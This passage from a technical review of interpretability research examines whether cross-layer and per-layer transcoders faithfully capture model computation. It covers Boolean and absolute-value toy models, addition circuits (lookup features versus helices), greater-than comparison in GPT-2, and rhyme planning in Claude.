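Lange and colleagues trained a CLT, with 32 features per layer, on the network's activity for all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active features per input. But under enough pressure towards sparsity, its second-layer features were never active. The CLT used only eight features, which all read the raw inputs at the first layer and wrote to the outputs of both layers. Four corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true. Each of the other four responded when the two inputs of one pair were equal, and cancelled output that would otherwise have been wrong.

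This is a lookup table, and a simplified version shows why one step is enough. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. With three similar features, one for each of the other inputs where $i$ is 1, the sum equals $i$ on every input. An attribution graph built from such a CLT would run straight from the inputs to the answer. Its replacement score would be 1 because there is no reconstruction error, yet the graph would wrongly predict that setting $e$ to 0 leaves $i$ unchanged.

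Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reconstructed the network perfectly, and they did recover the second step. The second-layer transcoder's encoder had non-zero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the transcoder was active only on inputs that make the expression true. It could have built its own lookup table from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which are still in the residual stream at that point, but it did not.

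Lange and colleagues use the directions in which layers write to distinguish a real sequence of steps from several layers building up the same feature, as in the chain of Copenhagen features. If a later layer adds more of what an earlier one wrote, a single feature is a fair summary. If it writes in a largely unrelated direction, it has turned one feature into another. In the Boolean network, $i$ has a different direction from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, so merging the two layers is a mistake.

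### Why training favours the shortcut

CLT training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but not keeping the model's intermediate steps. In a CLT that keeps only the $k$ strongest features, an active feature can write to any number of later layers and still count as only one of the $k$.

Anthropic's training procedure does take the size of the decoder vectors into account. A feature $i$ that reads at layer $\ell$ with activation $a_i^\ell$ adds the penalty

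$$\lambda \tanh\!\left(c\,\big\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\big\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh is roughly proportional to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when it is large.

Suppose the feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers. By Pythagoras' theorem, the joined vector has length

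$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}.$$

If $N$ separate features each wrote one of these vectors, the vectors' lengths would add up to $rN$. With 16 layers, the penalty is based on a length of $4r$ for the single feature and a total of $16r$ for the separate ones.

The tanh widens this gap for strongly active features. If its input is 2, the feature's penalty is $0.96\lambda$. A second decoder vector of the same length raises the input to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, and the penalty to $0.99\lambda$. A separate feature of the same strength in the later layer would add another $0.96\lambda$, about 30 times as much as the extra decoder vector adds. So if an active early feature can predict what a later layer will add, the penalty strongly favors using that feature over a separate later one.

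CLTs from outside groups share this incentive. The library by Draye and colleagues applies the same tanh penalty to the joined decoder vectors. The Cross-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues has no penalty, but it ranks each feature by its activation times the length of its joined decoder vectors, so a feature is more likely to be selected if it writes to more layers.

One might object that a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same job, which should make shortcuts expensive. But the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, and a lookup table can be large while using only one entry at a time. The Boolean network itself has an average of 1.25 active neurons per input, one in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. A lookup table with a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron would average only 0.75. It would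 need 12 features instead of five, but training doesn't charge for unused ones. (These counts ignore a rescaling of the activations before training, so they don't apply directly to the trained CLT.)

The size of the lookup table starts to matter as the number of inputs grows. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a two-step network needs 21 neurons, while a table with one feature per true combination needs 1,024. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for much of what a language model does, and a CLT would then have to keep the intermediate steps. Shortcuts seem most likely where a few common inputs lead to predictable results, as with well-known facts and stock phrases. Because the bias is against intermediate steps, it would not create the Texas step in Claude's Dallas graph, but it could exaggerate the direct edge from Dallas to Austin.

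### Signs of skipping in language models

If a CLT's early features perform computation that the model does in later layers, the CLT should have many active features in its first layers and few in its last. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. They trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so that the PLTs, like the CLT, could use more features in some layers than in others.

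In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the number was similar across layers. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer design rather than from GPT-2's early layers. But it doesn't show that the CLT skipped steps, because a CLT that correctly represented a long-lasting feature once, at the layer where it first appears, would also have fewer active features in later layers.

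The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaked in the middle layers and, across layers 5 to 27, tracked how hard each layer was to reconstruct (correlation 0.85). The first layers had more active features than their difficulty would suggest, with 13.8 in layer 3 against an average of 10 per layer. The last layers had very few, although they were still moderately hard to reconstruct, because features from earlier layers partly accounted for their outputs. Zhuo and colleagues cite the argument about decoders to explain the early layers. They trained no PLTs for comparison, so we can't separate the effect of the cross-layer design from other causes.

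Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT and Google's PLTs. The prompts were a mix of memorised text, sentences they had written themselves, and sentences from the internet. (The write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.) For each graph, they calculated how much of the positive influence on the most likely next token came from features up to layer $n$:

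$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n}\sum_{e\in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l}\sum_{e\in E_l} w_e},$$

where $E_l$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $l$ and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. With the PLTs, this share grew roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

Part of this difference comes from how features are assigned to layers. A CLT feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to layer 20 counts as a layer-1 feature, so its whole contribution appears early even if it is a fair summary of what the model does. Different groups also trained the CLT and the PLTs, so this comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2. Still, a graph with almost everything in the first two layers can show few intermediate steps.

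A different kind of check compares CLT features with the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. The paper takes this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several of the model's layers build together need not match one neuron in one layer, so the same correlation could appear in a faithful CLT.

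### Two accounts of a software licence

The most detailed example concerns the MIT licence, a short legal text included with much free software. It gives users the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the text and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model relies on recall alone or also uses its general knowledge of language.

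The PLT graph suggested that the model singled out "sell" by combining two groups of features. Late in the model, at the word "or", one group promoted every form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other group responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more present-tense verbs, such as "edit" and "build". The verb-list features received input from the earlier verbs and from features for software and legal text. The "sell" features received input from features for the phrase "and/or" and for the licence setting, and they also had some direct connections from words specific to this licence. Lange and colleagues read these direct connections as a small memorised correction on top of general grammar.

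The CLT graph looked much more like pure recall. It also had a feature for forms of "sell" and another that was active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in this graph.

They then tested whether those missing features reflect something real in Gemma. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and none of the others. Steering them with a multiplier of −0.7 changed Gemma's prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". The same features were active on an invented licence with a similar list, which Gemma couldn't have memorised, and steering them there moved the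 predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

This is good evidence that the features control the verb's form in Gemma, in both memorised and new text. The result would be harder to explain if the features were only artefacts of the PLTs. However, steering tests how the features affect the output, and gives less evidence about what activates them. Gemma could recall from the licence text alone that the next word is a present-tense verb, and the same features would then pass that information on. Activation patching could test this by copying in activations from a version of the licence with "publishing, distributing, sublicensing". This should change the verb's form if Gemma follows the grammar of the list, and have much less effect if it relies on recall triggered by other parts of the text.

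Lange and colleagues accept that the case doesn't settle which graph is right. Gemma may really use a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT is faithful and the PLTs have added structure that isn't in the model. A reader suggested that the CLT might simply have missed a middle-layer feature in this one example. Lange and colleagues replied that this was their point, since the training objective makes such omissions likely, and said they were working on more cases. The two tools disagree on this licence, but a single example can't show how often that happens.

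### Does a skipped step matter if the output is right?

Another reader questioned how much the Boolean example matters, arguing that an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the CLT's output would then differ from the network's.

Lange and colleagues liked the suggestion but hadn't run the test. A hand calculation with the simplified lookup table shows that its output can differ from the real network's. On the input (2, −1, 1, 1), neuron $e$ is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so the real network gives $i = 1$. All four lookup features stay at 0, so the table gives $i = 0$. The table matches the network perfectly on its 16 training inputs, so the difference doesn't appear there.

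Lange and colleagues didn't accept, however, that faithfulness is only about new inputs. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. Another commenter asked whether a one-step explanation matters if a single layer could do the whole task anyway. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and this model used two steps.

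The disagreement narrows if predictions include the effects of interventions. Even on a familiar input, setting $e$ to 0 should change the answer if the two-step explanation is right, but not if the one-step explanation is. If a developer wants to correct a false belief in the middle of a model's reasoning, a graph that skips the step holding that belief won't show what to change, even if it predicts every ordinary output correctly.

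### How a single layer's transcoder can go wrong

PLTs recovered the right steps in the Boolean network, but they can be unfaithful in a different way. Chris Olah of Anthropic showed this with an even simpler function. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder on a one-layer model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number do this exactly:

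$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most training inputs were random. Each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and in ordinary data the transcoder learned almost exactly the right pair of features for each number. Olah then made one input appear again and again. This was the list $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The model treats $p$ like any other list, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it, of the form

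$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The feature checks whether the input resembles $p$ and, if so, outputs $p$. (Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are a learned scale and threshold.) Training produces this feature because it handles the whole list alone, whereas the correct solution needs three active features on $p$, one for each 1 in the list. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the features for the first three numbers also stopped being active on $p$. Across a range of settings, memorisation depended on how often $p$ appeared multiplied by the strength of the training penalty on active features.

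With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the special feature gives the right answer on $p$, since 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If the first input drops to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) when no other feature is active. Each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs, while each of the model's outputs depends only on the corresponding input.

A feature for one particular input isn't always a mistake, because language models do memorise text. The MIT licence appears many times on the web, so it probably appears repeatedly in the text used to train transcoders too. A feature that is active only on the commas in the licence's list of verbs could reflect Gemma's memorisation of the licence, or it could be a shortcut that only the CLT learned. Olah's experiment involved a single layer, so PLTs can make the same mistake. Retraining both kinds of transcoder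 on text without the licence would help show which features depend on repetition in the transcoder's own data.

Olah traced the error through the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the true model at $p$, only the diagonal entries are non-zero. With the special feature, every entry linking the first three inputs to the first three outputs is non-zero. A transcoder can therefore produce the right output with the wrong Jacobian.

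On real models, the match seems poor. For one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of Google's PLT and the MLP it replaces. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The low figure somewhat overstates the problem. Olah expects even a good transcoder to match imperfectly, because models spread each feature over neurons that also serve other features, and this overlap adds small effects to the Jacobian that an explanation can safely ignore. Still, the low similarity is a reason not to assume a PLT graph is correct whenever it disagrees with a CLT graph.

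### Proposed repairs

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising repair to be a change in how the penalty measures decoder vectors. It would add up the lengths of the separate vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. Writing to $N$ layers would then count as $N$, the same as using $N$ separate features, instead of $\sqrt{N}$.

They hadn't tried this, but Jakob Hansen, who has trained CLTs for Qwen-3 models, had and reported the result informally. It made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested that a further penalty on decoder length might help.

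The tanh may be part of the reason, because it caps a feature's total penalty at $\lambda$ even when the decoder lengths are added up inside it. A strongly active feature can therefore gain more decoders with almost no extra penalty. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder separately and then adding the results would remove that cap. Hansen measured the number of active features per layer, which is only an indirect sign of skipped steps. A better test would train the modified CLT on the Boolean network and check whether the second-layer feature appears.

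Another option is to limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. This would also save a lot of computation, since a full CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 sets of decoders and the limited version about 400. The joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues had already listed such limits as an open question, as a way to reduce computation. The limits would prevent long jumps, but not the error in the Boolean network, where the skipped step is in the next layer. They would also bring back some of the long chains that CLTs were designed to remove. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the transcoder misses one feature in such a chain, nobody can trace the path back any further.

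Lange and colleagues also consider directly penalising uneven numbers of active features, but this could make a CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. Their remaining proposal is to reward features that follow the activity of the model's real neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a related idea on PLTs by starting each feature's encoder at the direction of a neuron instead of a random direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. This isn't yet evidence of greater faithfulness. The same paper reports that many features move little from where they start, so some of the resemblance may come from the starting point.

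Olah's proposal is to penalise the difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating the full tables for a large model would be very expensive, but it is enough to compare their effects on random vectors $v$, since on average

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{T}}\,v\|^2,$$

where $J_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian and the left-hand side adds up the squared differences between all entries. In the absolute-value example, this removed the special feature, although some of the correct features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could cheat by adding features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its Jacobian at almost no cost in sparsity. The tanh penalty makes this harder than a simpler penalty on total activity does.

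Jacobian matching should in principle also detect a skipped step. In the Boolean network, when the expression is true, a small change in $e$ changes $i$ by the same amount. The corresponding Jacobian entry is zero in a CLT with no active second-layer features, so the penalty would reflect the difference.

Until someone trains a CLT for a large model in one of these ways, researchers can check individual cases in the original model. Lange and colleagues recommend blocking the signal between the two layers in question rather than only removing a neuron. The behaviour should mostly survive if both layers are building up the same feature, and should fail if the later layer needs the earlier layer's result. Blocking the signal is easy in the Boolean network because each value has its own direction. In a language model, the researcher first has to find the direction that carries the intermediate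 result, and a CLT that has skipped the step can't identify it.

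## Addition and number comparison: lookup features or a general method

Lookup tables also appear in Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, but here Anthropic's researchers believe the table is part of Claude and not an artefact of the transcoder. A month before they published this account, two MIT researchers had found that three open models instead place numbers on a spiral and add them by a general method, much like turning the hand of a clock.

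### How Claude adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two paths in Claude's graph. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which works out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

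The researchers call the features in the middle of each path lookup features because each one works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The entry for 6 and 9 is also used for 16 + 29 and 76 + 9, so 55 digit pairs cover the last digit of every possible sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, goes too far in describing every sum as having its own lookup feature.

Anthropic's researchers argue that a feature cannot recognise a sum in a single step. A feature applies a threshold to a total, and each of the two numbers makes its own contribution to that total. If $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$ is the total before the threshold, then

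$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Suppose the feature should be active whenever the sum is 5. Both terms on the left must then be positive, so at least one term on the right must be too, and the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The researchers say this limit applies to Claude's neurons as well as to transcoder features. So there must be an intermediate step, although the argument doesn't show it has to be a table of digit pairs.

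Interventions on Claude mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal activation, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Claude would be expected to give that answer if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the match in the first case may be partly luck.

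A test outside arithmetic is more convincing. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed Claude's prediction to 1998. Claude has no access to this method when it describes its work. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

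### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the model's representations of numbers and did not use transcoders. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. In each model, the residual stream at a number's token fits a helix, which is a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. For a number $a$, the fit is

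$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model's activations. The first entry grows with the number. Each of the other pairs places it on a circle, like the hand of a clock with $T$ hours.

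To add two numbers, the model would turn each hand by the sum of the two angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round (216°) and 59 is nine tenths (324°). Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and a half, and halfway round is 5. All four circles work in the same way:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
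| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95 or 195 |

The linear entry can separate 95 from 195. In principle, the circle with period 100 makes the three smaller circles unnecessary, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would give the wrong answer. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the extra circles protect the model against these errors. Their simulation of addition using only a straight line fitted to GPT-J's numbers got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

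The researchers tested the helix with activation patching. For example, they could run GPT-J on 12 + 59, replace the activation at the first number with the helix's value for 36, and measure how much the logit for 95 rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the correct logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the model's true activation. A fit using the nine directions along which the activations vary most, which has as many parameters as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. The helix isn't just a flexible curve that would fit anything, because a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, and the original helix also worked for numbers that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

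The evidence that models add by rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the process most closely in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate how the MLPs produce the new helix. Adding two angles requires multiplication, as in

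$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b,$$

and they only conjecture that the model uses an identity like this. They also found that the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models', and think that Llama probably uses a modified method.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with both accounts. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the strength of the period-10 pattern in the model's outputs. But a model with Claude's two paths would make the same mistakes if it got the last digit right and misjudged the size of the sum.

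### Later evidence from Llama

Researchers disagreed about whether language models add with a general method or with many heuristics before anyone built attribution graphs. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which proposes its own layer-by-layer account of addition in Llama 3 8B, divides earlier work into studies that find an algorithm and studies that find a "bag of heuristics". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), belongs to the second group. They studied largely the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark and concluded that individual neurons implement many separate rules of thumb. Because they studied neurons rather than transcoder features, transcoders can't be the only reason researchers see heuristics.

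*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest later support for circles. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not use a circle with 12 positions, even though months repeat every 12. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activations from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, and never named a month. Sometimes it gave 114, perhaps because month questions never require a hundreds digit. Even when the model had answered the month question wrong, the copied activations gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

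They also trained linear probes to read off a sum's position on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, using only addition prompts. They then used the probes to steer Llama's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence that Llama uses the circles, because the probes weren't trained on those tasks. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and they acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

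Most of the combining happens in the layer 18 MLP, where the researchers identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that the model uses for all four tasks. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each writes to the circle that matches its own pattern of activity. This fills a gap, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest for Llama. It also shows that a small number of separate neurons can carry out a general method.

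### How a transcoder can break up a circle

In the joint survey of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the helix and the lookup features differ because of the transcoder. The transcoder is trained to preserve information but not the geometry of the model's representations, so it can "shatter" one continuous shape into many separate features.

A circle of ten digits shows why this might happen. A transcoder would typically need two active features to describe a point on the circle by its coordinates, with separate features for positive and negative values because activations can't go below zero. With one feature for each digit, it can reproduce every point exactly using only one active feature at a time. Since training penalises only active features, it favours the ten separate ones. Each label would then be correct, but nothing in the graph would show that 6 lies between 5 and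 7.

The survey's second explanation is that an attribution graph covers only one prompt. The survey compares these graphs to "execution traces", which record what a program did on one input but not its general rule. It proposes merging graphs from many prompts, or training new kinds of replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

This second explanation applies less to Anthropic's addition study than to most of its other cases. The researchers recorded which of the 10,000 two-digit sums activated each feature, then examined the connections between features active on at least ten sums. These connections formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. So the lookup features are not a side effect of using a single prompt, though they could still be pieces of a broken-up circle.

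### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts are compatible on how models represent numbers. A lookup feature can read its inputs directly from two circles. For example, the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(b-9)}{10} - 1.9\right)$$

has a value of 0.1 for 36 + 59, because both cosines are 1. For 37 + 59 the first cosine falls to 0.81, and the unit is inactive. It responds only when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, so it is a lookup feature, but it takes its input from the circle with period 10.

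Character counting is a similar case outside arithmetic. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a deployed language model tracks a character count on a rippled helix. Features cover this curve piece by piece, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one location, so the helix and the features are both accurate descriptions of the same model. Anthropic's researchers took a similar view of addition and compared their features to high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. They also found features that circles don't describe well, such as one for sums whose first digit is 9.

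The disagreement is about the step that combines the two numbers. A model that uses a table has separate units for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, while one that uses a general method handles both with the same units. The architecture may matter. In GPT-J, as in Claude, a neuron applies a non-linear function to a single weighted total of its inputs, so no neuron can recognise a sum in one step. Llama's neurons multiply two such totals, which avoids this limit and supplies the kind of product that the trigonometric identity needs. A transcoder feature still uses a single total, so if one Llama neuron responds to every sum ending in 5, a transcoder at the same layer may need several features to do the same.

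But transcoders sometimes preserve the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, features that closely match a single neuron make up a substantial share of the active features in late layers. The other features vary more between training runs. If Llama's 28 addition neurons have matching features, a graph could directly show the neurons that carry out the general method. The match may be only partial, though. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, features that matched a neuron were typically active only about a third as often as the neuron.

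A direct test would compare two problems with the same answer, such as 36 + 59 and 37 + 58. If the model uses a lookup table, suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 in the original model should disrupt the first answer but not the second. If the model uses a general unit for sums ending in 5, any intervention that removes that unit's contribution should disrupt both. A researcher could run this test on all 55 digit pairs in Llama, using both transcoder features and neurons, and let attention respond normally.

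Examining the directions in which a transcoder's ten "sum ends in" features write would take less work. If these directions form a circle with the digits in order, the features are pieces of the model's circle, and researchers can recover the geometry from the transcoder's weights even though the graph doesn't show it. This would settle how the model represents the answer, but not how it calculates it.

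### Number comparison in GPT-2

Goodfire's test on GPT-2 small used a simpler numerical task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had traced this ability to particular MLP neurons in *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?*. Together, these neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

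For Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten likeliest answers, they selected the 16 features with the largest direct influence. They then changed the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible answer. These were some of the clearest results:

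| Starting years (last two digits) | Answers the feature promotes |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers, while suppressing large ones |
| Odd years | Even numbers, while suppressing odd ones |
| Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

Some of these features are sensible heuristics, but none is a general rule for "greater than". The first promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. The second and third work only for a narrow range of years, like entries in a table. The fourth favours the wrong answers, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence on one of the outputs.

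The parity feature is the strangest, because whether a year is odd or even doesn't affect whether it is later. It ranked sixth of 146 for the answer "20". In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire's researchers think it represents opposition in general, with even numbers as the opposite of odd ones, which would explain both patterns. They didn't test this by steering the feature.

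The CLT circuit is less tidy than the earlier one. Its most influential features depend less on the starting year than the neurons do, while others respond to far fewer years, and several have no counterpart among the neurons. Part of the difference probably comes from how the features were chosen. Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire chose features from one. A feature that promotes numbers above 12 looks useful when the starting year ends in 11, and the features that correct it for 1790 would not appear in the 1711 graph. Goodfire suggests combining scores over many prompts to see whether this gives a cleaner circuit.

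The joint survey puts more weight on sparsity than on the choice of prompt as the reason for the narrow features. If the choice of prompt is the cause, selecting features over all 100 starting years should bring back general features whose boundary moves with the year, as it does for the neurons. If sparsity is the cause, the same selection should produce a longer list of narrow features. Goodfire's measurements are also limited because they cover only each feature's direct effect on the answer. One feature that had an effect only for the year 11 was active before many other small numbers in ordinary text, and the researchers couldn't explain the mismatch.

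## Rhyme planning: the Claude experiment and its test on Qwen-3

In the arithmetic tasks, a model only has to get the next token right, but in a rhyming couplet, the word that has to rhyme comes at the end of a line the model hasn't written yet. The model could improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing a rhyme word first and then writing a line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise but concluded that it plans.

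### The "grab it" couplet

The researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built an attribution graph for the last word and found that an important group of features was active on the newline token, before the second line began. If Claude had improvised the rhyme, features for the sound and features for the meaning should have come together at the end of the second line to promote "rabbit".

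In the graph, features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which promote the output "rabbit". The full graph is messier and includes features for words that share the "ab" sound in "grab".

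To test the graph, the researchers changed features at the newline and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the features for the planned words and rhyme sounds and injected others in their place, which had a large effect on which word ended the line. One of the injected features, for "green", came from a separate poem. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelled, so it is not specific to planning.

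Anthropic's researchers also tried the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It had an effect only at the newline. The two suppressed features are active only there, so the injection of "green" is the more informative part of the test. But Anthropic's interventions keep attention patterns frozen, so a word injected at another position could reach the end of the line only if an attention head was already drawing on that position. The test also covers only one couplet.

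The evidence so far suggests that the newline affects the last word. To test whether it also affects the words in between, the researchers built a second graph, for the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features were active there and promoted a group of features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the wording to suit "habit". They then let Claude rewrite the whole line under each intervention, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred. The structure of the line changed along with its last word.

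In a broader test, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 if each poem received both words. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", a line about "the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines suit their new endings, which supports the idea that Claude writes towards a planned word. But neither rhymes with "light", because the injection overrode the rhyme. The 70% figure therefore measures how often a word injected at the newline controls the end of a line, not how often Claude plans a rhyme without intervention. The count may also be generous, since one of the lines shown as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

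Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lacked features for the planned words in the other half, or Claude doesn't always plan. The paper's text also doesn't state how strongly they steered in the poem experiments, so it is hard to judge whether the injected features were close to the strength they reach in ordinary use, or to match the test on an open model.

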